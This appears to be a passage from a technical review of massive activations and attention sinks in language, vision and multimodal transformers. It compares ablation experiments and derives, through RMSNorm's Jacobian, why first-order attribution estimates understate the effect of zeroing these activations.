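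The evidence that massive activations act as biases is weakest for Gemma-3-12B without the beginning-of-sequence token. Its perplexity on C4 rises from 24.91 to 27.92 when the massive activations are set to zero, and to 26.75 when they are set to their means, which is more than half as large an increase. Owen and colleagues found that massive activations in this model also occur at words such as "polished" and "cold". A single mean for all later positions may fit none of these words well, or the activations' values may carry some information about the text.

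### Clamping whole dimensions

Repeating the edit at every layer can rule out regrowth. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, did this in GPT-2, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. In each model, Li clamped the three feature dimensions with the largest activations at every token and after every block, holding each dimension at either zero or its median for that layer.

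The table gives the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) and the average share of attention that goes to the beginning-of-sequence token.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Attention share before | Attention share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.4 | 9.2 | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 14.1 | 0.675 | 0.049 |

Clamping randomly chosen dimensions raised the loss by at most 0.18, so all three models depend heavily on the targeted dimensions. Only Llama-3-8B loses its attention sink when those are clamped. Its tokens attend to themselves and to the token just before them about as much as before, and the attention that had gone to the sink spreads thinly over the rest of the text.

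Sun and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own mean, which preserves it. The median over a layer is an ordinary value, because most tokens have ordinary values even in the dimensions where massive activations occur. Clamping a massive activation to that median therefore removes it, much as setting it to zero does. Neither intervention tests whether the model ignores small variations in the activation.

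The two studies seem to get opposite results for GPT-2. Its perplexity barely changes in Owen and colleagues' test, but in Li's the loss rises from 3.8 to 8.3, equivalent to a perplexity increase from about 45 to about 4,000. The difference could arise because massive activations regrow after a single edit. It could also arise because Li overwrites the three dimensions at every token, including any useful values that ordinary tokens hold there. GPT-2's sink survives, which favours the second explanation because the damage must then have another cause than the loss of the sink. Clamping only the first token at every layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

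Li attributes the difference in sinks to architecture. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm and encodes position by rotating each query and key in full. In Li's account, such models create the sink through a few dimensions, while models with LayerNorm create it elsewhere. The evidence is only suggestive, because the test covered three models and eight sequences. Llama-3-8B was the only model with RMSNorm, and it is also about 20 times larger than Pythia-410m. Li also notes that clamping whole dimensions is a stronger intervention than Sun and colleagues' edits.

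Independent evidence supports the result for Llama. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prevented massive activations from forming in LLaMA3-8B by removing the first layer's feed-forward update to the beginning-of-sequence token and leaving everything else in place. No attention sink formed at any depth. They also measured the entropy of the hidden states, which is low when one direction dominates the vectors at all positions. Entropy normally drops to 0.02 bits, but without the update it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits. This intervention directly changes only one token and inserts no artificial value, so the loss of the sink in Li's experiment is unlikely to be a side effect of the wider clamp.

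Newer designs also depend on massive activations. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Recent model families such as Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use this design. Massive activations in these hybrids peak just before each remaining full-attention layer. When Su and colleagues deleted the four largest values at the input of every such layer in six hybrids, average accuracy on eleven benchmarks fell by between 21.9% and 63.6% of its normal level.

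### Weakening the first token

A milder intervention than removing massive activations may even help. Shi and colleagues worked with a version of Qwen3-4B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Starting at the layer where massive activations emerge, they set some dimensions of the first token's vector to zero as it entered each attention block. They chose the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm gains and varied the fraction they set to zero.

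| Dimensions set to zero | Mean score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 |
| 30% | 64.88 |
| 50% | 64.74 |
| 70% | 64.63 |
| 100% | 37.89 |

Partial masking weakened the attention sink without removing it. These scores are the basis for Shi and colleagues' argument that sinks carry useful signals.

The evidence that full masking does harm is much stronger than the evidence that partial masking helps. The best average gain from partial masking is about half a point. Applying the mask to a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without further training lowered all five scores slightly, by between 0.07 and 0.8 points.

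It is also doubtful that the partial mask weakens the massive activations. Shi and colleagues tried masking the dimensions with the largest values at the first token instead of those with the largest gains. Masking 10% of the dimensions by value cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 86.69% to 29.10%, close to guessing, while masking 70% by gain left it at 86.25%. The gain-based mask therefore probably misses the massive dimensions until it covers every dimension. If so, the small improvement comes from removing other parts of the first token's vector, and the experiment has not tested a moderate reduction of the massive values.

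### The objection that zero is abnormal

If part of the damage comes from the abnormal state that removal creates, these experiments overstate how much the model depends on the massive activations. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that, in general, zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can still disturb later components that matter, because every component reads from the same residual stream. In that study, zero ablation required keeping more components than mean ablation did to maintain high performance.

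For ordinary activations, replacing a value with zero often has about the same effect as replacing it with its mean. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced randomly chosen values inside the attention heads of several models. With half of these values ablated in Mistral 7B, the model's top next-token prediction was correct 49.7% of the time under mean ablation and 48.0% under zero ablation, compared with 60.1% in the intact model. Most of the values they studied are centred near zero, so the two replacements are nearly the same.

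*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also compares zero ablation with mean ablation, for units involved in grammar. The damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the mean activation is about 0.0001 or less. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the mean often differs significantly from zero. Massive activations are a more extreme case, with means in the thousands, so the high correlations found for activations with near-zero means don't apply to them.

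Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that ablation hurts a model in two ways. It removes information that the activation carried, and it adds noise by moving the activation away from its usual value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, turn a similar distinction into a measurement. They call the loss of information about the input "deletion" and the misleading effect of the replacement value "spoofing". To reduce spoofing as far as possible, they replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage. For a component A and a constant a, the damage is

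Δ(a) = E[ L(M with A set to a, M) ]

where M is the model's prediction, L is the loss of the altered model relative to the intact one, and E is the average over inputs. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that makes Δ(a) smallest.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*. The average damage from a randomly drawn value is the average of Δ(a) over the possible draws, which can't be lower than the minimum, Δ(a*). Since a* already removes all the information, any damage beyond Δ(a*) must be spoofing. Li and Janson applied this to the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, in a task where the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% of the damage of zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage of mean ablation, so most of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing.

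The mean is a constant, so Δ(a*) for a massive activation can't exceed the damage from mean ablation, which is close to zero in LLaMA2 when measured by perplexity. The two measures differ slightly, because perplexity compares predictions with the real text and Δ compares them with the intact model's predictions. By Li and Janson's definition, nearly all the damage from zeroing a massive activation is spoofing, and the activation has almost no importance. The same would be true of an ordinary bias parameter, because a constant carries no information about the input.

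Optimal ablation measures how much the model relies on the information an activation carries about the text. Zero ablation remains the relevant test for a bias, but a zeroed activation may be abnormal for the model, which could inflate the measured effect.

Ordinary tokens have values close to zero in these dimensions, so zero itself is not unusual there. But LLaMA2-7B hardly ever processes a whole text in which no token has a massive activation. Any method that removes them all creates this situation, whether it sets them to zero, sets them to an ordinary value or prevents them from forming, so choosing a better small replacement value can't avoid the problem.

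Some collapses are too large for missing information to be the whole explanation. Even with no information about a text, a model could assign equal probability to every token, which would give a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-7B reach perplexities far above that. Llama-3-8B does too in Li's experiment, with a loss of 14.1, well above the 11.8 that equal probabilities over its roughly 128,000 tokens would give. These models assign high probability to wrong tokens, which suggests that their later layers are processing vectors they were never trained to handle.

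Retraining gives a rough idea of how much of the damage is of this kind. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the first token's attention input fully masked throughout. Its mean score on the five benchmarks was 62.24, compared with 37.89 when they applied the same mask only after fine-tuning and 64.43 with no mask, so the model had learned to compensate for most of the loss. These scores can't isolate the effect of the massive values, because the full mask removed everything that later tokens could read from the first token in the masked layers. On the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems, where they masked only one layer during testing, the full mask didn't reduce accuracy without retraining (20.89%, compared with 20.26% for the unmasked model), but fine-tuning with the mask lowered it to 14.59%.

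## Vision transformers and multimodal models

In a text model, the first token has nothing earlier to attend to, which makes it a reliable place for massive activations. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token. It has no equivalent of the first text token, because every token can attend to every other. Many vision transformers also add a class token, which corresponds to no patch and collects information for classification.

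### Massive activations in image models

Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for massive activations in three kinds of vision transformer. CLIP learns to match images with captions, DINOv2 learns from images without labels, and MAE (masked autoencoder) learns to fill in hidden patches. At the ViT-L size, which has 24 layers and 1,024 feature dimensions, CLIP and DINOv2 have massive activations but MAE doesn't. In MAE ViT-L, feature dimension 927 has large values at all tokens, so it looks more like an outlier feature. Two smaller models, MAE ViT-B and DINOv2 ViT-S, have no massive activations either.

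CLIP and DINOv2 ViT-L have fewer than four massive activations per image. As in text models, these occur in the same feature dimensions, and their values stay close to their means over 1,000 images, but the patch where they occur varies between images. CLIP ViT-L first has them at layer 13 of 24, later than LLaMA2-7B, which has them from layer 2 of 32. DINOv2 ViT-L also develops them only in its later layers, and they are absent from the output of its last layer.

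Massive activations may start late in vision transformers because their position varies. A language model can identify the first token by position alone, but how much information is lost by overwriting an image patch depends on what the patch shows, and the model may need several layers to compute this. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They did test whether CLIP ViT-L depends on the values by overwriting the two largest at layer 13 and measuring accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used CLIP without further training, so it picked the class name that best matched each photograph.

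| Massive activations in CLIP ViT-L | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 75.5% |
| set to zero | 59.8% |
| set to mean | 75.5% |

CLIP shows the same pattern as LLaMA2, but its accuracy drops less. The LLaMA2 models fell to chance, while CLIP kept about four fifths of its accuracy on a test where chance is 0.1%. The edit may have been incomplete, since an image can have a third massive activation and later layers may produce new ones. CLIP may also depend less on these values, because the first half of the network runs without them.

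The position of massive activations varies between images, which also changes what mean ablation does. Sun and colleagues found the massive activations in each image and overwrote them at those positions. A more common procedure replaces the activation at each position with the average for that position over many images. Suppose a value of 1,000 occurs at one of 256 patches, a different one each time. The average at any single position is then only about 4, so the common procedure would remove the massive activation and can amount to zero ablation.

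### Register tokens

Attention in vision transformers also tends to concentrate on a few stray patches, which makes attention maps hard to interpret. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding register tokens, which are learned vectors that enter the model alongside the patches but carry no part of the image. Training with registers produces smoother attention maps, and the DINOv2 models trained this way do better on downstream tasks than the originals. Darcet and colleagues suggested that registers gather information about the image as a whole.

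Sun and colleagues instead regard registers as learned biases whose content doesn't depend on the image. Their evidence comes from ViT-G, the largest DINOv2 model with registers, where they found massive activations only in register 3, one of the four registers, and not in the patches. Register 3 also received most of the class token's attention in the last layer.

To test this, they replaced all register features after every layer with their averages over 10,000 ImageNet training images. They did the same with MAE models, whose dummy token works like a register when the classifier uses only the patches.

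| Model | Original accuracy | Registers fixed to their means |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S, 4 registers | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B, 4 registers | 84.8% | 85.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L, 4 registers | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G, 4 registers | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| MAE ViT-B, 1 register | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| MAE ViT-L, 1 register | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| MAE ViT-H, 1 register | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Fixing the registers removes any information about the image from them but changes accuracy by at most 0.2 points, so these models can classify ImageNet photographs without that information.

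Replacing registers with their means does not harm the model, but this does not show that registers act as biases, because the replacement would also be harmless if the model ignored them. Sun and colleagues report no zero ablation of registers. The attention on register 3 makes it unlikely that DINOv2 ViT-G ignores its registers, but the MAE models might. MAE ViT-B and ViT-L have no massive activations, so their scores are evidence only about registers in general.

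ImageNet accuracy also doesn't show what registers contain. They might hold a summary of the whole image that the class token also holds, so losing one copy wouldn't lower accuracy. Or they might hold information that rarely helps distinguish between classes, such as the lighting or the number of objects. Losing that information might still hurt other tasks, such as labelling every pixel or estimating depth. Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel out. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a change of 0.2 percentage points is a net change of 100 images, but many more predictions could have changed.

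Training a small classifier to predict properties of the image from the register vectors alone would test Darcet and colleagues' suggestion more directly. Both explanations could be right, because the massive entries of register 3 may be constant while the other three registers, which have no massive activations, vary with the image.

### Image tokens in a language model

In a multimodal language model, a vision encoder, often a vision transformer such as CLIP, turns the image into a set of vectors. A projector converts these into the language model's format, and the language model processes them as tokens in the same sequence as the text. Massive activations can therefore form in both the encoder and the language model. According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026), the language model largely ignores the tokens that have unusually large vectors in the encoder, and its own sinks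 form at other image tokens.

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied visual attention sinks, which are image tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever the question, in LLaVA-1.5-7B and several other models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens have large values in feature dimensions 1415 and 2533, the same two as in LLaMA2-7B, from which its language model descends. Kang and colleagues note that the sinks usually lie in the background, though this is only slightly more common for sinks than for image tokens in general. In photographs from Pascal-VOC, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens.

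Not every visual sink has massive activations in the sense used so far. Kang and colleagues count a token as a sink if its largest value in the known dimensions is at least 20 times the root mean square of its vector. In a vector of 4,096 entries, one entry meets this threshold if it is about 21 times the typical size of the others, whereas a massive activation must be around 1,000 times the median.

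Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Spike*, applied both criteria to 25 multimodal models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using 300 photographs for each. In 21 of the models, Kang and colleagues' criterion selected at least 83% of all image tokens. The stricter criterion never selected more than 1%. By the stricter criterion, ten of the 25 models form massive activations at image tokens. The largest ratio in each of those ten was at least 5,278, while the largest in any of the other fifteen was 877.

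The ten include Qwen2.5-VL-32B, three Qwen3-VL models and four InternVL3.5 models. Even in these ten models, not every photograph produces a massive activation at an image token. The share that does ranges from 1.7% to 100%, depending on the model.

For image tokens, as for text, a step-up block writes the large values when its input lines up with a particular direction. In nine of the ten models, the step-up block for image tokens comes later than the one for text, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it comes ten layers later.

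Ngnawé and colleagues also found that massive activations at image tokens depend on the text sink. Before the step-up block, the image token that will develop them gives much of its attention to the first text token. When the researchers blocked this attention, the token failed to develop massive activations on 75 to 100% of images in most models. Its attention moved to other image tokens with larger value vectors, whose content overwrote its state before the step-up block. This supports the no-op explanation of sinks, because attending to the text sink had protected the token from unwanted content.

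The image tokens' vectors partly determine which token will develop massive activations before they enter the language model's first layer. Ngnawé and colleagues measured how much each token has in common with the rest of its image by projecting its vector onto the average of the others. In 43 to 97% of the images with a massive activation, the token that carried it was among the 10% that had the least in common with the rest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* reports that visual sinks also resemble each other across images at this stage, with similarities above 0.95. The two findings are compatible, since a token can resemble the sinks of other images while having little in common with the other tokens in its own image.

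### Removing visual sinks

Kang and colleagues write that removing visual sink tokens has little effect on performance, but their experiment only blocked attention from text tokens to the sinks, leaving the sink tokens and their activations in place. Blocking attention to the same number of randomly chosen image tokens reduced performance significantly. The sinks also added much less to the text tokens' residual streams than other image tokens did.

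This leaves open where the blocked attention goes. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, traced it in ten models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. They defined a visual sink as an image token outside the queried object that receives at least 100 times the average attention for image tokens. In the models they examined, the size of the hidden state did not reliably identify these tokens, but the direction of their keys did, because it is close to that of the text sink's key.

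Zhang and colleagues edited the keys accordingly. With û for the direction of the text sink's key, scaled to length one, they changed the key k of each visual sink to

k′ = k − (k · û − m) û

where m is the median of k · û over all image tokens. The sink's key then points towards the text sink no more than an ordinary image token's does. The hidden state, the query and the value vector stay the same, so the massive activation, if there is one, survives in the layer where the edit takes place.

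In four models with ordinary attention (Qwen3-VL-4B, Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B), attention returned to the text sink, increasing its share by 10 to 21 percentage points. Attention on the queried object stayed the same. Accuracy changed by at most three points, and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed. The visual sinks had received 29 to 77% of the attention within the image but contributed only 3 to 16% of the length of the attention output, because their value vectors are short.

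Ngnawé and colleagues went further and prevented the massive activations from forming. They estimated the direction t that triggers the step-up block and removed it from the block's input at every image token:

x′ = x − (t · x) t

The residual stream keeps the original x, so this edit changes only the feed-forward block's input. The table gives the percentage of images with a massive activation at an image token before and after the edit. It also gives the change in accuracy on short-answer questions (VQAv2) and in CIDEr, a score for how closely captions match human ones.

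| Model | Before | After | Question accuracy (points) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 100% | 0% | +2.6 | +0.158 |
| Molmo2-8B | 100% | 45.5% | −0.3 | +0.008 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 71% | 0% | −0.6 | +0.003 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 61% | 16.5% | +0.2 | −0.001 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.5% | 32.5% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 49% | 0% | 0.0 | −0.007 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35% | 0% | 0.0 | 0.000 |
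| InternVL3.5-4B | 16% | 3% | −0.4 | +0.010 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9% | 0% | +0.1 | +0.008 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 4.5% | 0% | 0.0 | −0.005 |

In the last eight models, 1,599 of 1,600 answers to yes-or-no questions about the objects in an image stayed the same. However, the test covers only roughly 500 removals, because about 610 of the images had a massive activation to begin with and about 100 still had one after the edit. Yes-or-no answers are also hard to change. When Ngnawé and colleagues zeroed the whole input of the feed-forward block at every image token, the median model still gave the same answer 99% of the time. The stable scores on short answers and captions are better evidence, although they too include images that never had a massive activation.

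Pixtral-12B and Molmo2-8B react more strongly to the edit than the other eight models. Only 13% of Pixtral's captions and 53% of Molmo2's stayed the same, compared with 63% and 88% after removing a random direction, so much of the change is specific to this edit. Pixtral's scores went up, so its captions didn't get worse by this measure. These are also the only two models in which nearly every image produces a massive activation. A model can come to depend on a constant only if the constant is always there, which may be why the other eight hardly react. Two models are too few to establish this, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave the function of these activations open.

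The two kinds of intervention seem to give conflicting results for Pixtral. Changing the keys of its attention sinks hardly affected its answers, but preventing the massive activations changed most of its captions. This may be partly because the tasks are different, and one changed word early in a caption can alter everything after it. But the activations may also have effects that don't depend on other tokens attending to them, and changing the keys can't reveal those effects.

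### When removal is catastrophic

These results narrow the claim that a model can't work without its massive activations. None of the three interventions changed the massive activations at the first text token. In the models with ordinary attention that Zhang and colleagues tested, the attention that had gone to the visual sinks shifted to the first token's sink. The LLaMA2 experiments zeroed every massive activation in the text, so no sink remained to receive the attention. Models have collapsed only when every sink was removed.

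LLaMA2-7B may also have a spare attention sink at the first full stop or line break, but Sun and colleagues zeroed the massive activations there and at the first token together. If the multimodal results carry over, zeroing only the activations at the full stop or line break would do little damage.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that multimodal models still need their sinks as a group. They took 60% of the attention from all sinks, text and visual, and spread it over the other image tokens. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved slightly on several benchmarks when they did this only in heads that focus on the image, but when they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they report. This damage fits the no-op explanation of sinks. The intervention also changed attention links and left the activations in place.

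Most of Gemma-4's layers use a sliding window, in which a token can attend only to a limited number of tokens before it. When a large image comes between the text sink and the question, the question is too far away to attend to the sink in those layers. Zhang and colleagues found that a few image tokens there receive 63 to 81% of the attention within the image. When they shrank the image until the whole prompt fit in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention moved back to the text.

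Gemma-4's visual sinks are therefore substitutes rather than redundant extras. Their value vectors are of ordinary size and dominate the attention output of their layers. The key edit changed Gemma-4's output far more than it changed the other models' outputs, but it did not remove the sinks from the attention map, so the size of the change is a poor measure of what the model would lose without them. Zhang and colleagues identified these sinks by attention, so the sinks' importance doesn't establish that massive activations in Gemma-4 are important.

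### Checking thousands of image tokens

Exact tests become slow when images are large. In Pixtral-12B, the visual sinks receive on average 2,093 times a uniform share of the attention within the image, so the images must have more than 2,000 tokens. A model with 36 layers and 2,000 image tokens has 72,000 hidden-state vectors at image positions. Patching each one separately at one forward pass a second would take 20 hours for a single image, and about 250 days for the 300 photographs in Ngnawé and colleagues' survey. Testing every individual activation would take several thousand times as long.

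This makes the low compute requirements of attribution patching especially attractive for multimodal models. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, used it to find attention heads involved in particular tasks. For their exact interventions, they removed selected directions from the hidden states at text tokens and left the image tokens unchanged, to isolate the language model's role. This kind of experiment can't show whether the model needs a massive activation at an image token.

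In a text model, a researcher who distrusts the gradient can keep a short list of exceptions. For LLaMA2-13B, the list has two entries, both at the first token. Researchers cannot make such a list of positions for images, because the massive activations can move even when only the image quality changes. Ngnawé and colleagues applied six common distortions, such as noise and increased brightness, to images for the ten models. In the three Qwen3-VL models, when an image had a massive activation both before and after a distortion, it was at a different token in at least 85% of cases. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it moved in only 6 to 14% of cases.

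The total number of affected images can stay nearly the same even when many individual images gain or lose a massive activation. Brightening the images for Qwen3-VL-32B lowered the share with a massive activation only from 41% to 39%, but 39 of the 200 questions gained one and 43 lost one.

The feature dimensions stay fixed, so researchers can still search for massive activations by dimension and size. One forward pass per image is enough to find the few tokens with massive values in the known dimensions, and a few more passes can test them by exact ablation. These checks take little compute, but the researcher has to know in advance that the activations need them. Scores averaged by position over many images would give little sign of this, because each position has a massive activation in only a small fraction of the images.

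This movement also affects patching between two inputs. Massive activations often sit at different positions in two images, unlike in two texts, so patching a single position can remove a massive activation or insert a new one. Attribution patching then has to estimate the effect of a very large change, as it does when a massive activation is zero-ablated.

A near-zero attribution score for a massive activation may be correct. In one photograph that Ngnawé and colleagues ran through Qwen3-VL-8B, a patch of sky had a massive activation in the same feature dimension as the first text token. Based on their evidence, preventing the activation at the sky patch would probably not change the model's answer, so a low attribution score there would be accurate. If Qwen3-VL-8B depends on its first token as LLaMA2-7B does, the same low score at that token would be a false negative. A researcher could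 not determine which score to distrust from the activation's size or feature dimension.

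## Mathematical analysis: why the first-order estimate is small

### The replacement value

Whether a low score for a massive activation is an error depends on the replacement value. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing the current value a with a′ as (a′ − a) · ∇ₐM. When a′ equals a, this estimate is zero whatever the gradient. The estimate is correct in this case because the patched run is identical to the original, so the exact effect is also zero.

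This happens at the first token whenever two prompts open with the same word, because the hidden state there depends on nothing else in the prompt. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared ways of patching parts of a hidden state in fourteen language models and never patched the start-of-text token.

Mean ablation is nearly the same case. It moves a massive activation only slightly and hardly changes perplexity, so a small estimate is again correct.

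The first-order estimate can differ greatly from the true effect only if the replacement is far from the activation's usual value, as zero is. Kramár and colleagues exclude this case. We therefore need to explain why −a · ∇ₐM, the first-order estimate of the effect of zero ablation, might be small when the ablation actually makes the model collapse.

### How RMSNorm scales the gradient

Every path from a hidden state to the output passes through at least one normalization step. In the RMSNorm formula, yᵢ = √d · hᵢ / ‖h‖, the length ‖h‖ itself changes when an entry changes, with slope ∂‖h‖/∂hⱼ = hⱼ/‖h‖. The quotient rule then gives

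∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ = √d · (δᵢⱼ/‖h‖ − hᵢhⱼ/‖h‖³)

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Write ĥ for h/‖h‖, the direction of h, and I for the identity matrix. The matrix of all these slopes, called the Jacobian, is

J = (√d/‖h‖) · (I − ĥĥᵀ)

For a small change in h, the bracket removes the part of the change that points along h, and the factor in front rescales the rest. The backward pass applies the same matrix to the gradient. If g is the gradient of the metric with respect to y, then

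∇ₕM = (√d/‖h‖) · (g − (ĥ · g) ĥ)

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, derive the version with learned gains and with ε, a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Their Theorem 2 bounds the length of the gradient:

‖∇ₕM‖ ≤ (largest gain / rms(h)) · ‖g‖

Here rms(h) is the root mean square of the entries of h, which equals ‖h‖/√d if we ignore ε. For a given g, the largest possible gradient is therefore inversely proportional to ‖h‖, the length of the hidden state.

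The reduction is large for a massive-activation token. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, √d is 64. An ordinary hidden state of length 30 has a factor of 64/30, or about 2.1. A hidden state of length 2,968, typical for the first token in LLaMA2-7B, has a factor of 64/2,968, or about 0.0216, which is about 99 times smaller.

In gradient × activation, the large activation more than offsets this. In the hidden state of length 30, a typical entry is about 0.47. An activation of 2,557 is about 5,500 times larger, so the product of activation and factor is about 55 times larger than for the typical entry. More generally, if all of h grows tenfold, the gradient through RMSNorm shrinks tenfold and their product stays the same, so size alone can't make gradient × activation small.

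Theorem 2 also holds only for a given g, and g may be larger at an attention sink than elsewhere. The backward pass weights gradients from later tokens by the same attention weights that the forward pass applies to values, so a token that many others attend to receives gradients from many tokens. Chen and colleagues measured much larger gradients at the first token's normalized input than at other early tokens.

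### Why rescaling has no first-order effect

The other factor in the Jacobian, I − ĥĥᵀ, matters more for gradient × activation. It makes the gradient through RMSNorm perpendicular to h:

h · ∇ₕM = Σⱼ hⱼ · ∂M/∂hⱼ = 0

The sum in the middle adds up gradient × activation over all entries of the hidden state. It must be zero because multiplying h by a constant leaves y unchanged, so shrinking h slightly can't affect the metric.

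Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved nearly the same result for LayerNorm. They study attribution methods in which each component's score is its share of the output, so the scores before and after a layer should have the same total. For gradient × activation they find

total before LayerNorm = (1 − Var/(ε + Var)) · total after LayerNorm

where Var is the variance of the entries. The bracket equals ε/(ε + Var), which is close to zero whenever ε is small compared with the variance. They call this a relevance collapse.

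The collapse also affects ordinary tokens. With ε = 0.00001 and 4,096 entries, a hidden state of length 30 keeps about 0.005% of the total and one of length 2,968 keeps about 0.0000005%, both of which are practically zero.

In a massive-activation token, two entries account for almost all of the length of the hidden state h. Setting them to zero is therefore almost the same as shrinking h along its own direction, which has no first-order effect. In an ordinary hidden state, the length is spread over thousands of entries, so removing any two changes the direction of h about as much as its length.

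### The skip connection

The gradient is exactly perpendicular to h only along the path through the normalization step. The residual stream also carries h past the block unchanged. Chen and colleagues accordingly write the full gradient at a block's input as a sum:

∇ₕM = g_skip + g_norm

The part g_norm comes back through the block and its RMSNorm, so it is perpendicular to h. The part g_skip is the gradient just after the block and can point in any direction. Therefore h · ∇ₕM = h · g_skip, which need not be zero.

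If h is doubled, the block still receives the same normalized vector and computes the same update u. The next hidden state is 2h + u, whereas a pure rescaling would give 2(h + u). The update now has half its original weight relative to h, which changes the direction of the vector that the next block normalizes.

Following the argument through the remaining blocks shows how large the sum can be. Since h_next = h + u,

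h · g_skip = h_next · g_skip − u · g_skip

The term h_next · g_skip is the same kind of sum one block later, so one can expand it in the same way. After the last block this sum is zero. At the position that predicts the next token, the final RMSNorm makes it zero, and the states at other positions can no longer affect that prediction. Only the updates remain:

h · ∇ₕM = −Σⱼ uⱼ · gⱼ

where uⱼ is the update that later block j adds at this position and gⱼ is the gradient just after that block. The total score of a hidden state is thus minus the total score of everything that later blocks add to it.

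For most of a model's depth, these updates are tiny compared with the massive activations, so they add little to the total. LLaMA2-7B has one clear exception in block 62, the step-down block. Its input is normalized, so even after a 5% reduction of the massive activations in an early layer, the block should still subtract almost the full amount. This would leave the largest dimension near −128 instead of at an ordinary value below 1. The last attention block could then pass this error on to later tokens.

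A first-order estimate includes this effect, so the total score of a massive-activation token need not be exactly zero. But this effect may be largely unrelated to what happens when the massive activations are removed entirely. Without them, the input to block 62 no longer has its usual direction, and the block probably doesn't make the subtraction at all.

### A worked example

We can calculate the size of the error through a single RMSNorm using an example hidden state with 4,096 entries. Two entries are 2,557 and −1,507, the averages of the two largest activations in LLaMA2-7B, and we assume the others together have a length of 30. The whole vector then has a length of 2,968. RMSNorm turns the two large entries into 55.1 and −32.5 and shrinks the rest to a length of 0.65.

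If both large entries become zero, only the remainder is left, and RMSNorm stretches it from length 0.65 to length 64. The normalized vector is now almost perpendicular to the original one. Two perpendicular vectors of length 64 are about 90 apart, so the input of the next block moves by about 90.

The linear estimate is the Jacobian times the change in h. Write h = s + r, where s holds the two massive activations and r the remainder. Removing the massive activations changes h by −s. The Jacobian maps h itself to zero, so J(−s) = J(r), and the estimated movement is

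(64 / 2,968) · 30 ≈ 0.65

This is about 140 times too small. The estimate is much better if only one of the two activations becomes zero.

| Activations set to zero | Actual movement of y | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,557 and −1,507 | 90.1 | 0.65 |
| 2,557 only | 63.5 | 28.0 |
| −1,507 only | 33.7 | 28.0 |

Removing 2,557 alone leaves −1,507 in place, so the vector turns towards the dimension of −1,507, and the Jacobian reflects this turn. Removing −1,507 alone turns the vector the opposite way. The two linear estimates have equal length and point in almost exactly opposite directions, so they nearly cancel when added, although the actual movements don't.

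Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a general form of this for patching. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole if the rest has an effect of the opposite sign. In the example, the estimate for one massive activation is 43 times the estimate for both together.

The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of component. A single massive activation can have a substantial gradient × activation score even though its gradient is tiny. When the component is the whole vector at a position, the method adds up the scores of its entries, and the total is almost zero. Zero ablation experiments such as those on LLaMA2 remove all the massive activations together, which is the case where the linear estimate is least accurate.

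The table shows how far y moves, but the metric depends on what later layers do with y. The linear estimate of the change in the metric can't exceed 0.65 · ‖g‖ for joint removal or 28 · ‖g‖ for a single activation, where g is again the gradient with respect to y. If ‖g‖ is very large, even 0.65 · ‖g‖ may be a noticeable score.

The assumed length of 30 hardly affects the comparison. If every other entry had a magnitude of 0.2, the median in LLaMA2-7B, the remainder would have a length of about 13 and the linear estimate would be 0.28. If the remainder had a length of 100, the estimate would be 2.2. The actual movement stays between 89 and 91 in both cases.

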